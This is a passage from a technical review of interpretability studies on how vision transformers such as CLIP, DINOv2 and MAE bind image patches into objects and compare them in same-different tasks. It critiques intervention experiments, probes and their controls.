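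The argument is stronger for shape than for color. Every part of an orange cross is orange, so each of its four tokens can get the color from its own pixels. No single patch shows the full outline of a cross, and the obvious way for a token to get the rest is attention within the object, which peaks at layer 3. But the set has only 16 shapes, so a quarter of an outline may often be enough to identify the shape, and each token might do so without information from the others.

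The test was also easier than the training, because Lepori and colleagues measured accuracy by copying each source token into the matching position of the base object, upper left into upper left. The reported scores therefore do not show directly how well shuffled swaps work. Repeating the test with shuffled tokens would be a small addition, and a drop in accuracy for shape would indicate that the tokens still hold partly separate fragments of the shape.

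### Early success, and a control with the wrong object

In CLIP B/16, DAS found separate directions for color and shape in the early layers, in both tasks. Moving either the color or the shape of one object into another changed the answer as the algorithm predicts. From layer 5 on, these swaps scored at chance or below. The object codes thus form in the first few layers, while attention is still mostly within objects.

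The early success is evidence against the rival algorithm with 256 identity numbers, at least if the source objects usually had shapes of their own. It also makes it unlikely that the early layers only pass along image fragments for the later layers to match, subject to the reservations about shuffling above. It does not show that the later layers can compare new colors, since a network with separate color codes could still recognize matches using sixteen detectors, one for each color.

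DAS trains the swap to produce the predicted answer, so the training itself might create some of the success. For that reason, Lepori and colleagues followed the advice to apply DAS only to the residual stream. As a control, they also applied the trained swaps to the wrong object in the source image. For example, if the source contains a brown object and a green one, and the base image needs brown to produce a match, the control inserts green. If the network had spread the properties of both objects over all the object tokens, the wrong object would have worked nearly as well as the right one.

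The control did no better than chance, as expected if each object's tokens hold that object's own properties. Even a perfectly specific swap would score around 50% in the control if the two directions are equally common. When the source is a "same" image, both of its objects have the new color, so either one will break the match in the base. When the swap is meant to turn "different" into "same", the wrong object cannot supply the needed color. The control shows that the swap draws on one particular object in the source. It doesn't test whether the color swap leaves shape alone. The evidence for that comes from the main experiment, in the trials that turn "different" into "same".

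DINOv2 gave similar results, and Lepori and colleagues describe its object representations as highly disentangled. The ImageNet, DINO and MAE models and the network trained from random weights showed the pattern less strongly.

Low scores in those four models may have more than one cause. Wu and colleagues point out that interchange accuracy can seldom rise much above a network's accuracy on the task, because a network that often errs on ordinary images will also err on edited ones. This ceiling limits the network trained from random weights, which got only 80.5% of ordinary discrimination images right, and it may lower the RMTS scores of ImageNet and DINO, which got fewer than 90% of ordinary images right. The ceiling cannot explain a weak discrimination result for MAE, which was nearly as accurate as CLIP on ordinary images. MAE evidently judged familiar objects correctly without codes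 as cleanly separated as CLIP's, though it might do less well on unfamiliar ones.

A weak result can also come from a failure of the search. Wu and colleagues write that when a search finds no alignment, "it could easily be a failure of the alignment search algorithm." DAS searches for a linear subspace that one rotation can isolate. If a network kept color and shape separate in a curved or shape-dependent way, they would appear entangled under DAS, but another editing method might still change one property alone.

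### Why the swaps stop working at layer 5

In CLIP's later layers, scores fall well below the 50% expected by chance. Every pair calls for a changed answer, so these scores mean that the network mostly kept its original answer, which scores at chance would not have shown. The later layers were no longer relying on the properties that the swap had changed in the object's tokens.

One explanation is that the network had already compared the objects, so their colors no longer affected the answer. The small network of Geiger and colleagues shows a similar decline. In its first hidden layer, swaps of the two pair judgments succeeded every time in the best setting. With the same setting, they succeeded 57% of the time in the second layer and 50% in the third, although the network solved the task perfectly. Presumably the later layers had combined the two judgments into the final answer, leaving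 no separate judgment to replace.

The other explanation is that the information had moved. If layer 4 copies an object's color into other tokens and later layers read the copy, editing the original changes nothing. The copy could sit in the second object's tokens, the background or the classification token. Lepori and colleagues suggest that processing may move into background tokens, and attention to the background does begin to rise around layer 4. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a comparable case. Its experiments swapped image tokens to change the order of two colored squares while keeping their colors fixed. Swapping the squares' tokens together with the strips of background behind them switched the model's answer to the wrong color, and the researchers concluded that background tokens also carry information about order. This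 shows that background tokens can hold information about objects, but order is a different property from shape or color, and the same-different models may not store information this way.

The perceptual stage covers layers 0 to 5 if measured by attention, but it ends a layer earlier if measured by whether the object codes still control the answer. In the discrimination task, attention between the two objects peaks at layer 6. If the network compared them only then, it should still respond to a color swapped in at layer 5. The swap already fails there, so some comparing or copying must happen before the peak, which fits the steady rise in attention between the objects through the early layers. In RMTS, attention peaks at layer 5, which agrees better with the failure of the swaps.

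RMTS also differs in later layers, where its scores stay around 50% instead of falling toward zero. A swap with no effect would score near zero there too, so the object tokens in those layers must still hold something that affects the answer. This may well be the final answer itself, which DAS could learn to copy. Splitting the test pairs by whether base and source have the same answer would check this. If the swaps copy the source's answer, they should succeed almost always when the answers differ and almost never when they agree.

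Repeating the color swap at layers 5 to 8 on different groups of tokens could show whether the network has already finished the comparison or has moved the color information to other tokens. An experimenter could first swap color in the edited object's tokens alone, then in those tokens together with the second object's tokens, the background tokens or the classification token. If the color information has moved, the swap should work again once it includes the tokens that now hold it. If the comparison is finished, swapping color should not restore the effect, whichever tokens are included.

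## Being one object and being two matching objects

The experimenters could swap the color or shape of a cross by editing its four tokens together because they knew which tokens belonged to it. The network is not given this information. Researchers call the grouping of patches into objects binding.

The word "same" can refer to binding, where two patches belong to one object, or to matching, where two separate objects have the same shape and color. In a photograph of two identical parked cars, a network that grouped patches by appearance alone would group the two windshields together, even though they belong to different cars, and would separate the left car's windshield from its wheel because they look different.

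Binding patches into an object depends on their location, but judging that the two cars match requires ignoring it. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) prove that if two tokens have the same content and the same position vector, every attention head computes the same weights for both, so both receive the same output. The tokens of two identical windshields can therefore diverge only because their position vectors differ. Similarly, in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) treat an object as a set of features and allow no two objects to have exactly the same set, noting that location often distinguishes objects that are otherwise alike.

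### Why a comparison of objects needs binding

CLIP B/32 does not need to bind patches together in the same-different images, because each object fits inside one patch. In ViT-B/16, each object spans four tokens, and the network can build a code for the whole object only if each of these tokens takes in information from the other three but not from the other object. If every token drew equally on both objects, each would hold a mixture of two colors and two outlines, and the network would have no separate codes to compare.

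A network could still answer correctly without binding. Every discrimination image contains exactly two objects, so they match whenever the image contains only one color and one shape. The network could check this without assigning colors to objects. The color swaps don't rule out this shortcut, since turning the orange cross brown also leaves the image with only one color. The shortcut would fail with three objects. For example, an orange cross, an orange star and a brown cross repeat both a color and a shape, but no two of them match.

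Huang and colleagues measured how well a model keeps track of which color goes with which shape in crowded images. Each image showed 18 objects out of 64 possible combinations of eight colors and eight shapes. They defined the binding information in a representation $Z$ as

$$I(O;Z) = H(O) - H(O \mid Z)$$

Here $O$ is the list of objects present, $H(O)$ is the uncertainty about that list before $Z$ is known (39.9 bits in their test set), and $H(O \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty after $Z$ is known. In DINOv2-Large, probes recovered 92.2% of this information from the final layer's patch tokens but only 48.5% from the classification token. A network that compared objects only after summarizing them in the classification token could therefore lose information about which features belong together. The loss may be small in the same-different images, which contain two or four objects.

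### Reading binding from pairs of patches

Li and colleagues tested whether pretrained vision transformers represent binding. They defined a predicate, IsSameObject, that takes the vectors $x$ and $y$ of two patches at some layer and gives the probability that they belong to the same object. They trained several probes to compute it from the frozen vectors, using labeled photographs of everyday scenes from the ADE20K dataset.

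| Probe | Formula |
|---|---|
| Linear | $\sigma(Wx + Wy + b)$ |
| Diagonal quadratic | $\sigma(x^{\top} W y + b)$, with $W$ diagonal |
| Quadratic | $\sigma(x^{\top} W_1^{\top} W_2\, y + b)$ |
| Pointwise | $\sum_c p(c)\,q(c)$ |

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the $W$ matrices and $b$ are learned. The quadratic probe projects both vectors into a space with far fewer dimensions and takes their dot product there, except that some dimensions count negatively. The pointwise probe turns each patch into a probability distribution over labels, $p$ for one patch and $q$ for the other, and then measures how closely $p$ and $q$ agree.

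The linear probe cannot represent whether two patches belong to the same object. Before $\sigma$, it scores a pair by adding one number for each patch. If we choose two patches from the left car and two from the right, the two same-car pairs have the same total score as two cross-car pairs made from the same four patches, because both totals add the same four numbers. The probe therefore can't score both same-car pairs above both cross-car pairs.

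Pointwise probes that use object classes fail on the cars for another reason. If every car patch gets a probability of 0.9 for "car" and 0.1 for "boat", any two car patches score 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, whether they come from one car or two. Li and colleagues also trained a pointwise probe on the identities of individual objects, and it too did worse than the quadratic probe.

The quadratic probe was the most accurate from the middle layers on, reaching 90.2% at layer 18 of 24 in DINOv2-Large. Always answering "different" would have scored 72.6%, because most pairs of patches come from different objects. A single threshold on the distance between the patches' embeddings scored 77.2%.

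Li and colleagues conclude that the model represents binding in quadratic form. The gap between the linear and quadratic probes is weak evidence for that, because no linear probe could have succeeded. Each token might carry a label for its object, and multiplication might be needed only to compare two labels. The researchers' own analysis of four identical cars fits this reading. They subtracted the vectors of one car's patches from those of the matching patches on the other three, and the differences formed three separate clusters, one for each of the other cars.

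The four sizes of DINOv2 reached peak accuracies between 86.7% and 90.2%. A large transformer trained on ImageNet labels reached 84.2%, the large CLIP model 82.9% and the large MAE model 76.3%, only 3.7 points above the trivial baseline.

### What happens when the signal changes

Li and colleagues tracked how DINOv2-Large represents two identical red cars across its layers, using a probe that scores whether two patches belong to the same object. Before layer 12, the probe correctly gave low scores to pairs of patches from different cars. The scores then rose, and many were close to 1 by the final layer, so the probe often scored two matching objects as one. A linear probe for each patch's coordinates also became markedly less accurate at layer 21. Li and colleagues suggest that the network uses position to bind patches in its middle layers and later discards it in favor of information about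 what kind of object each patch shows.

They also tested whether the binding signal matters to the model's performance. At layer 18, they shuffled the part of each token that the probe reads among the patches of the image, then trained new linear classifiers to segment the image by category and by individual object. The average overlap between predicted and true regions fell from 44.1% to 39.2% for categories and from 35.1% to 28.2% for individual objects. DINO's training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675. In the opposite edit, they used human-drawn outlines to give every patch of an object that object's average binding vector. The overlap rose to 37.0% for individual objects but fell slightly to 43.6% for categories.

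The larger loss on individual objects would be expected if shuffling damaged binding. But shuffling any sizable part of the vectors might hurt segmentation, and the published comparison has no control that shuffles an equally large part unrelated to binding. Li and colleagues say they have not established a causal link between binding and performance on later tasks. They measured only segmentation and the training loss, so it is still unknown whether same-different judgments rely on this signal.

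### A signal that fades with distance

In October 2026, Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, reported that the 90% figure hides a strong dependence on distance. Using the same kind of probe, he measured how often it links two patches of one object that lie $d$ patches apart, and fitted the curve

$$P(\text{same} \mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c$$

The length $\lambda$ sets how quickly the signal fades with distance, and $c$ is the value at which it levels off. For DINOv3-Large, the successor to DINOv2, on the COCO photographs, the probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs of patches to 0.44 for pairs more than fifteen patches apart, with $\lambda$ about 5.5 and $c$ about 0.43. CLIP gave a similar curve. At a given distance, object size made little difference, but large objects contain more pairs of patches that are far apart. On ADE20K, accuracy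 on same-object pairs dropped from 97.5% for objects of two to four patches to 61.6% for objects of 64 patches or more.

Singal argues that the floor reflects object class. The probe was 12 to 13 points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two objects of different classes, even after he matched the pairs for distance or object size. A threshold on plain similarity between the vectors showed a gap of only 5 to 6 points. The link between the floor and class is less secure, because it rests on a correlation across four layers in each of two models. If it holds, the signal that remains at long range identifies two patches as "car" but not which car each belongs to.

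The decay may come partly from how Singal trained the probes. He balanced the number of same-object and different-object pairs but did not match their distances, and patches of one object usually lie close together. In *Objects as Addresses*, Sabri, Bilodeau and colleagues (2026) found that proximity alone gave an AUC of 0.79 on COCO pairs from objects of one category. (AUC is the chance that a random same-object pair scores higher than a random different-object pair, so guessing gives 0.5.) Singal found the decay with three kinds of probe and concluded that it belongs to the representation, but all three could have learned the same preference for nearby pairs. He concedes that some decay is close to expected and bases his case mainly on the floor and the effect of class. Training the probes on distance-matched pairs would show how much of the decay remains.

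Either way, the limit hardly affects the objects in the same-different studies, because two patches in a two-by-two block are at most 1.4 patches apart. With $\lambda$ at 5.5, the fading part of the signal loses about 23% of its strength over that distance, compared with 84% over ten patches. The evidence for a perceptual stage therefore comes from objects that are about the easiest multi-patch objects to bind, shown on a plain white background. A bus that fills half a photograph has parts more than ten patches apart, and its tokens may not all come to encode the same description of the whole bus. Enlarging the shapes from two-by-two to six-by-six patches and repeating the color and shape swaps would test whether whole-object codes still form.

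Distance also affects people, though less severely. In *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026) asked 72 students whether two dots on a photograph lay on one object or two. The students took longer to answer when dots on the same object were farther apart, but distance made little difference when the dots were on different objects. Average accuracy was 90%.

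### Does weak binding explain MAE?

MAE came last in Li and colleagues' ranking. In Lepori and colleagues' study, it also did not attend first within objects and then between them, and its codes for shape and color were less cleanly separated. Poor binding could plausibly explain all of this, but the two studies used very different setups. Li and colleagues probed a large MAE model on photographs without further training, while Lepori and colleagues fine-tuned a base-size one on small colored shapes.

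MAE ranks quite differently in other tests of binding. Tartaglini and Lepori (2026), in *I Walk the Line*, trained the same type of quadratic probe on images of two identical blobs placed 5 to 12 pixels apart. Sabri and colleagues used photographs with several objects of one category, and matched same-object and different-object pairs for distance and direction. They measured how well the weights of one selected attention head separated the objects, without training a probe. Adeli and colleagues trained a small classifier on the final-layer vectors at the two dots. The table compares the results. The column for Li and colleagues shows large models, and the other columns show base-size models.

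| Model | Li and colleagues: any two patches (trivial answer 72.6%) | Adeli and colleagues: two dots | Tartaglini and Lepori: identical blobs (trivial answer 50.1%) | Sabri and colleagues: objects of one category (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 90.2% | 89.0% | 98.7% | 0.795 |
| CLIP | 82.9% | not tested | 91.3% | 0.779 |
| ImageNet | 84.2% | 70.6–72.2% | 95.5% | 0.648 |
| DINO | not tested | 76.5% | 91.2% | 0.627 |
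| MAE | 76.3% | 80.7% | 99.0% | 0.812 |

MAE is the best of these models in the two tests where the objects share a category or are identical. Singal's results, however, match those of Li and colleagues. He found an AUC of 0.54 for a large MAE model and 0.85 for CLIP, although he used a single layer and a single probe for each. One possible explanation is that many different-object pairs in ordinary scenes also differ in kind, such as a car and a tree, which favors models that recognize categories well. MAE learned by reconstructing pixels, and it may be better at tracking which patches continue one another than at recognizing what they show.

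Binding scores also don't predict which models have two stages. CLIP and DINO score almost the same on the blobs, yet CLIP shows the clearest order of attention in the same-different tasks and DINO shows none. The ability to bind may be necessary but not sufficient for building object codes.

Tartaglini and Lepori also looked for the attention heads that perform binding. They moved a patch on the edge of a blob in and out of line with its neighbors and found heads, mostly in the first four layers, that attended more strongly when the outline continued across patches. Disabling the five most sensitive heads often lowered the probe's accuracy more on intact blobs than on scrambled ones, a result they call "positive, but somewhat preliminary." Those layers fall within the perceptual stage, so some of its local heads could be joining the pieces of an outline. Checking whether the same heads score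 as local in the fine-tuned CLIP model would test this.

The head score could also miss binding. Sabri and colleagues found that patches of one object often attend to a common region of the image, which need not be the object's center. Comparing where two patches attended was a better way to tell whether they shared an object than checking whether they attended to each other. In DINOv2, the average location of each patch's attention separated different people with an AUC of 0.935, even when the two patches showed different body parts. When the researchers replaced part of one patch's query (the vector that determines where it attends) with the corresponding part from a patch on another person, its attention shifted toward that person. Later heads still favored the original person, so the edit redirected one head without changing the object's identity throughout the network.

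If the common region lies outside the object, a head that keeps objects apart in this way would score as global. MAE's mixture of local and global heads is therefore not evidence that it can't bind. MAE's best head for separating individuals is in layer 11, the last layer, while CLIP's is in layer 8. MAE might separate objects too late for its middle layers to compare them, but these measurements come from pretrained models and photographs, and the results could differ for the fine-tuned same-different models.

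## Is the comparison independent of the objects compared?

Once the tokens of each object encode its shape and color, the later layers must determine whether the two objects' codes match. Lepori and colleagues asked how much this step depends on the particular shapes and colors. Ideally, any vector could replace the color code, and the answer would depend only on whether both objects had the same vector. Researchers have debated whether neural networks can perform such content-independent operations since at least 1988, when Fodor and Pylyshyn published their critique of these networks.

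### Grades of independence

A network could compare colors with a lookup table. It would have one detector for each of the 16 training colors and would find a match when the same detector responded to both objects:

$$\text{match}(a,b)=\sum_{k=1}^{16} f_k(a)\,f_k(b)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the color codes of the two objects, and $f_k(a)$ is 1 if $a$ is the code for color $k$ and 0 otherwise. A seventeenth color would not activate any detector, so two objects of that color would never count as a match.

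A rule such as $\|a-b\|^2$, the squared distance between the codes, is at the other extreme. For any two codes, it is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise, so it needs no list of colors.

Many rules a transformer could learn fall between these extremes. An attention head computes its weights from scores of the form $a^{\top} M b$, where $M$ is a learned matrix. In the simplest case, the head multiplies the two codes entry by entry and adds up the products. The code (1, 0) then scores 1 against itself and 0 against (0, 1), so matching codes score higher than mismatched ones. But it scores 3 against (3, 0), a different code. The rule works as long as all codes have about the same length, as those for the training colors might, and fails outside that range.

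Whether the comparison accepts unfamiliar codes is separate from how the network stores the result. Suppose the network subtracts one code from the other and keeps the difference. Every match leaves the zero vector, but orange minus brown is a different vector from red minus green, so "different" has no single form. A lookup table that handled only 16 colors could still store its result in a single form, by adding one fixed "same" vector to the tokens whichever detector found the match. Lepori and colleagues therefore needed one experiment for the inputs to the comparison and another for its output.

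*Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (Tong and Pehlevan, 2025) presents a theory of how multilayer perceptrons, which are simpler networks without attention, learn same-different tasks. The theory also predicts a range of outcomes, from "conceptual" to "perceptual". Networks at the conceptual end learn efficiently, form representations specific to the task and are insensitive to irrelevant perceptual details. Networks that change their internal features a lot during training behave conceptually, and those that hardly change them behave perceptually.

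It isn't clear how the theory applies to a fine-tuned CLIP model, which learned rich features in pretraining but changes them little during fine-tuning. Still, the theory makes it unsurprising that a network's comparison could be partly independent of the objects compared.

### Injecting colors that no image produced

Lepori and colleagues tested the inputs using the color and shape subspaces that DAS had found. They wrote a made-up vector into the color subspace of both objects, rather than copying a color from another image, and left the rest of each token unchanged.

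To turn "different" into "same", they took an image whose objects differed only in color and gave both objects the same made-up vector. To turn "same" into "different", they took two matching objects and gave each a different made-up vector. They did the same with shape. A network with a fully general comparison should change its answer in both cases.

They made the vectors in four ways, starting from the codes that the network had produced for the objects in a set of validation images:

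- **Added:** pick two of those objects at random and add their codes.
- **Interpolated:** pick two objects and average their codes.
- **Sampled:** measure the mean and spread of each dimension across all the codes, then draw each dimension separately from a normal distribution with that mean and spread.
- **Random:** draw each dimension from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, regardless of the codes.

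Suppose, with invented numbers, that the color subspace has two dimensions and the training colors are red (8, 2), orange (6, 4), green (4, 6) and blue (2, 8). Each dimension has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.2, and the two entries of every color add up to 10. The table shows one vector of each type. The added and interpolated vectors are both made from red and orange.

| Method | Example vector | Distance to the nearest training color |
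|---|---|---|
| Added | (14, 6) | 7.2 |
| Interpolated | (7, 3) | 1.4 |
| Sampled | (7.5, 7) | 3.4 |
| Random | (0.4, −1.1) | 7.6 |

The interpolated vector lies on the line between two colors. In the sampled vector, 7.5 and 7 are both ordinary values for their dimensions, but no color has two high values. The added vector is almost as far from the nearest color as the random one, though its direction is similar to those of red and orange.

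In CLIP B/16, the added vectors worked best, followed by the interpolated ones. The sampled vectors had limited success and the random vectors had none. All four methods did best in layers 2 and 3, near the end of the perceptual stage. This fits the color and shape swaps, which fail from layer 5 on. Once the network stops using the color subspace of the object tokens, neither a swapped color nor a made-up one there can affect the answer.

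Lepori and colleagues conclude that the comparison is not fully abstract, since it can't operate on arbitrary vectors. They also conclude that it does not rely on "rote memorization of specific object representations", since it can handle sums and averages of familiar codes.

### What success with sums and averages rules out

The success with sums and averages is good evidence against a table with 256 entries, one for each whole object, but weaker evidence against a table with one entry per color. Suppose each of 16 color detectors responds in proportion to how much of its color a code contains. The sum of the codes for red and green would then set off the red and green detectors at full strength. If both objects held that sum, the same two detectors would respond to both, and the network would report a match. If one object held that sum and the other held the sum of blue and orange, no detector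 would respond to both, and the network would report a mismatch. Both answers would be correct, even though the network has only the 16 color detectors to compare objects with.

The same detectors would do worse with averages, because an average of red and green would activate the red and green detectors at only half strength, perhaps too weakly to register. A vector drawn dimension by dimension would activate a random mixture of detectors, and a random vector near zero might activate none. A table of 16 color detectors could therefore produce the order that Lepori and colleagues found.

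The made-up vectors also lie farther apart when they are sums than when they are averages. Let $V$ be the variance of the familiar codes, added up over all dimensions. The average squared distance is $2V$ between two codes picked at random, $4V$ between two sums, and $V$ between two averages. Two sums are thus typically about 1.4 times as far apart as two familiar colors, and two averages about 0.7 times as far apart. When the correct answer is "different", a network with a fixed threshold for "close enough" would find the sums easier to tell apart than real colors and the averages harder. This alone could explain why adding worked better than averaging, whether or not the comparison is abstract.

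It can't explain the poor results for sampled vectors, though, because two sampled vectors have an average squared distance of $2V$, the same as two real colors.

Another difference between the methods complicates the ranking. For added and interpolated vectors, Lepori and colleagues combined matching patches, so the upper left token of an object received the sum or average of two upper left tokens. For sampled and random vectors, they wrote one vector into all four tokens of an object. If each token's code for shape retains some detail about its own part of the outline, four identical tokens would be unusual whatever vector they held. The two methods that worked best, adding and interpolating, were also the two that kept the differences between tokens. The researchers could test whether this matters by writing one averaged vector into all four tokens and seeing whether the success rate falls.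 They could also look at CLIP B/32, where each object has only one token and the problem doesn't arise.

The better evidence against a table of 16 colors comes from ordinary images. CLIP B/32 judged 95.8% of discrimination images correctly when both the shapes and the colors were new to the fine-tuned model. A strict lookup table would have found no matches among them. Detectors that respond to nearby colors could succeed, since a new shade of teal would activate the green and blue detectors to the same degree in both objects. But a bank of such overlapping detectors would, for practical purposes, be a general comparison that works over a limited range.

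### Why random vectors fail

The failure of random vectors might mean that the comparison is tied to the codes the network learned. Nothing in training rewards a more general rule. Apart from pixel noise, the 16 training colors differ along at most 15 independent directions, and fine-tuning does not train the network to detect differences along any direction outside these. Pretraining exposed CLIP to many more colors, but its own early layers encoded those too.

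Alternatively, the comparison might be more general than the test suggests, but the random vectors might disrupt the rest of the processing because they lie too far from anything the network normally receives. One possible cause is their size. The random vectors have a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension, whatever the scale of the real codes. In the invented example, two random vectors are typically 2 units apart, while two real colors are about 4.5 units apart. A network adapted to that scale could treat two different random vectors as the same faint color. If the real codes were instead much smaller than 1, the random vector would dominate the token, and the information about shape would shrink when the network rescaled the token before every attention step and every MLP.

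The depth of the edit also matters. A vector inserted at layer 3 passes through two or three more layers before attention between the objects peaks, so the failure might occur in those layers rather than in the comparison. Edited activations often fall outside the natural range, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* found for DAS and two other methods. Distance may also have a systematic effect. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites a result by Vaidyanathan and colleagues that activation patching estimates contain interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the original and patched activations.

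The sampled vectors match the real codes in the mean and spread of every dimension, so unusual scale can't explain why they mostly fail. But their combinations of values can still be unusual, like (7.5, 7) in the example. For a round cloud of codes with radius $r$, taking one coordinate from each of two points on its edge can produce a point as far as $1.41r$ from the center, outside the cloud. So the comparison, or the layers leading up to it, must be sensitive to how the dimensions vary together. This favors the reading that the network handles only codes resembling the learned ones, but it doesn't show that the limit lies in the comparison itself.

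Reporting the random-vector trials separately for each direction of change would help. If the network nearly always answers "same", it probably can't tell the random vectors apart. If it nearly always answers "different", it fails to match even two identical vectors, which would be stronger evidence that the comparison depends on learned codes. It would also help to give both objects the vector of a real color, then move that shared vector away from it in small steps, to see whether success falls gradually or abruptly.

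The failure counts against CLIP in the debate about whether networks can operate on arbitrary symbols, but it may hardly matter for judging images, because the comparison only receives codes that the earlier layers produce.

The novel-vector test also doesn't separate strong models from weak ones. The other pretrained models behaved much as CLIP did, including MAE and DINO, though these two lack CLIP's clear order of attention and have less cleanly separated codes. So the ranking of the four methods can't explain why CLIP generalizes better. It may largely reflect how the vectors are built, as the calculation of distances suggests.

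### "Same" and "different" as directions

RMTS allows a test of the output, because a network that solves it step by step needs an intermediate result for each pair. Lepori and colleagues trained a linear probe at every layer to read from the tokens of a pair whether its two objects matched. The probe multiplies a token vector $x$ by two learned vectors, $d_{\text{same}}$ and $d_{\text{diff}}$, and picks the relation with the higher score. Each learned vector is also a direction in the residual stream, so the researchers could add it to the tokens:

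$$x' = x + d_{\text{diff}}$$

Adding $d_{\text{diff}}$ raises the probe's score for "different" by $\|d_{\text{diff}}\|^2$, so the edit always moves a pair toward "different" on the probe's measure. The experiment tests whether the rest of the network also processes the pair as different.

RMTS makes this a fairly demanding test. Suppose the edited pair is two orange crosses, and the edit changes their relation from "same" to "different". The final answer should then change from "same" to "different" if the other pair matches, and from "different" to "same" if it doesn't. A vector that only pushed the final answer toward "different" would succeed in the first case but not the second, or about half the time in a balanced set. To succeed reliably, the vector has to change the relation of one pair and leave the later comparison between the pairs intact.

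In CLIP B/16, the probe's accuracy reached its ceiling at layer 5 and stayed there in later layers. The edit worked reliably at layer 5 but much less often in later layers. As a control, Lepori and colleagues added the direction for the relation that the pair already had, such as $d_{\text{same}}$ to two matching crosses. This had little effect at any layer, so it is unlikely that just any added vector of that kind disturbs the answer.

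In RMTS, attention within pairs also peaks at layer 5. At that layer, swapping an object's color or shape no longer affects the answer, but changing the relation in the same tokens does. This is good evidence that the network has by then replaced the comparison's inputs with its result, at least in the information that later layers use.

The added vector carries no information about crosses or the color orange, and it worked across pairs of different objects. Lepori and colleagues take this as evidence that CLIP represents "same" and "different" independently of the objects. However, the test images contained the same 256 objects as the training images. A stronger test would train the probe on half the shapes and colors and edit pairs made from the other half.

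The edit could also succeed if the network used no single "same" vector in ordinary processing. The network might keep a separate unit for each kind of match, one for two red crosses, one for two blue stars and so on, and a later layer might add up all 256 units. The probe could learn to add them up too, and $d_{\text{same}}$ would then contain a little of every unit. Adding it to a mismatched pair would activate all the units at once, and the later layer would signal a match.

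The researchers could check for this by measuring the average difference between matching and mismatched pairs separately for crosses, stars and other shapes. If those differences point the same way, the network does use one form across shapes. An addition can also succeed through a route that ordinary inputs never use. *Addressing divergent representations* builds a small circuit in which adding the average difference between two classes flips the answer by activating a unit that is otherwise inactive.

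### Readable but no longer used

After layer 5, the probe could read a pair's relation almost perfectly, but adding the corresponding direction no longer changed the answer reliably. Probe accuracy alone would have suggested that the relation mattered from layer 5 to layer 11.

The probe's success is still informative, because a linear probe cannot read the relation from two separate object codes. As in the test for binding, it can classify at most three of the four pairs red-red, green-green, red-green and green-red correctly. Averaged over every such set of four, its accuracy on evenly balanced pairs can't exceed 75%. Ceiling accuracy at layer 5 therefore means the network has already made a nonlinear comparison and stored information about the result in the tokens.

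The probe can't show whether later layers still read the relation there. One explanation for the drop is that the layers just after layer 5 copy the relation to other tokens, as the network may also do with an object's color. The probe could then still read the original, but editing it would have no effect. This fits RMTS, where attention between pairs peaks after attention within them.

The drop could also occur because the edit is too weak. It adds $d_{\text{diff}}$ without removing the token's existing information about "same", so the new signal has to outweigh the old one. Earlier studies usually normalize the direction and search for a good scale. Lepori and colleagues found that the unscaled direction worked well at layer 5 in CLIP. But token vectors may grow longer with depth, and the probe's length differs between layers, so the unscaled edit could become too weak in later layers.

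Swapping the relation with DAS would avoid the problem, because a swap replaces the old value instead of adding to it. Geiger and colleagues swapped pair judgments this way in their small network. If a DAS swap also failed after layer 5, a weak edit would be an unlikely explanation. To find where the information went, one could make the edit at layer 5 and check which tokens' probe readings change in later layers.

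The edit revealed a difference between the models that the novel vectors didn't. It worked in DINOv2 and both versions of CLIP but much less well in the DINO, ImageNet and MAE models. Lepori and colleagues also tried halving and doubling the added direction in the DINO and ImageNet models, but neither helped much. They conclude that these models don't use one representation of "same" and one of "different" regardless of what the objects look like.

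That conclusion fits the other differences between the models, but a failed edit could have several explanations. The weaker models solve most RMTS images made from familiar objects, so they must compare the pairs somehow. They might store the relation differently for different objects, keep it in tokens that the edit doesn't touch, or build it up over several layers so that changing it at one layer isn't enough. Scaling by 0.5 and 2 also covers only a narrow range. Still, MAE's high accuracy shows that a model can do well on familiar objects without a relation that can be edited this way.

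### "Somewhat abstract"

Lepori and colleagues describe the relations as "somewhat abstract" because the comparison doesn't rely on memorizing individual objects and because, in RMTS, the representations of "same" and "different" stay constant while the objects vary. The word "somewhat" fits the novel-vector results, which support a comparison that works on codes resembling familiar ones but show no sign that it works on arbitrary vectors. There is stronger evidence that "same" and "different" each keep the same representation across objects, but only in CLIP and DINOv2, and only for objects like those in training.

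The wording changed little between the first and final versions of the paper. Both use "somewhat abstract" in the summary and explain it in the list of contributions as "invariant to perceptual properties of input images". The experiments don't fully support that phrase. It describes the "same" and "different" directions reasonably well, but the comparison itself depends on what the color and shape subspaces contain, as the failure of sampled and random vectors shows. The evidence changed more. The first version compared CLIP with DINO, ImageNet and a network trained from random weights, and the final version added DINOv2 and MAE. The DINOv2 results showed that a model pretrained without captions can also represent the relation as a direction, and MAE was another accurate model in which the edit worked poorly.

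Neither version identifies the attention heads or MLPs that compare the objects. The experiments show where in the network the inputs stop mattering and where the result appears, which narrows the search to roughly layers 3 to 6. How the objects are compared there is still unknown, and Lepori and colleagues leave it to future work. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, by contrast, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) traced the choice of a relational answer in vision-language models to a few late heads.

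Finding the comparing heads in CLIP would also let researchers test the comparison without the rest of the network. They could take the matrix $M$ from each head's attention score $a^{\top} M b$ and compute scores directly for any pair of color codes, including vectors far from any real color. If equal codes scored highest throughout the color subspace, the failure of random vectors would have to come from other layers. If equal codes scored highest only near the training colors, the comparison itself would be limited to what the network had learned.

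## What a successful intervention can and cannot prove

Most of the evidence for two stages comes from editing the network's internal representations. Swapping a color into an object's representation in the early layers flips CLIP's answer, as does adding a "different" direction to the representation of a matching pair at layer 5. Researchers usually infer from such results that the network represents the variable where they edited it and uses it to reach the answer.

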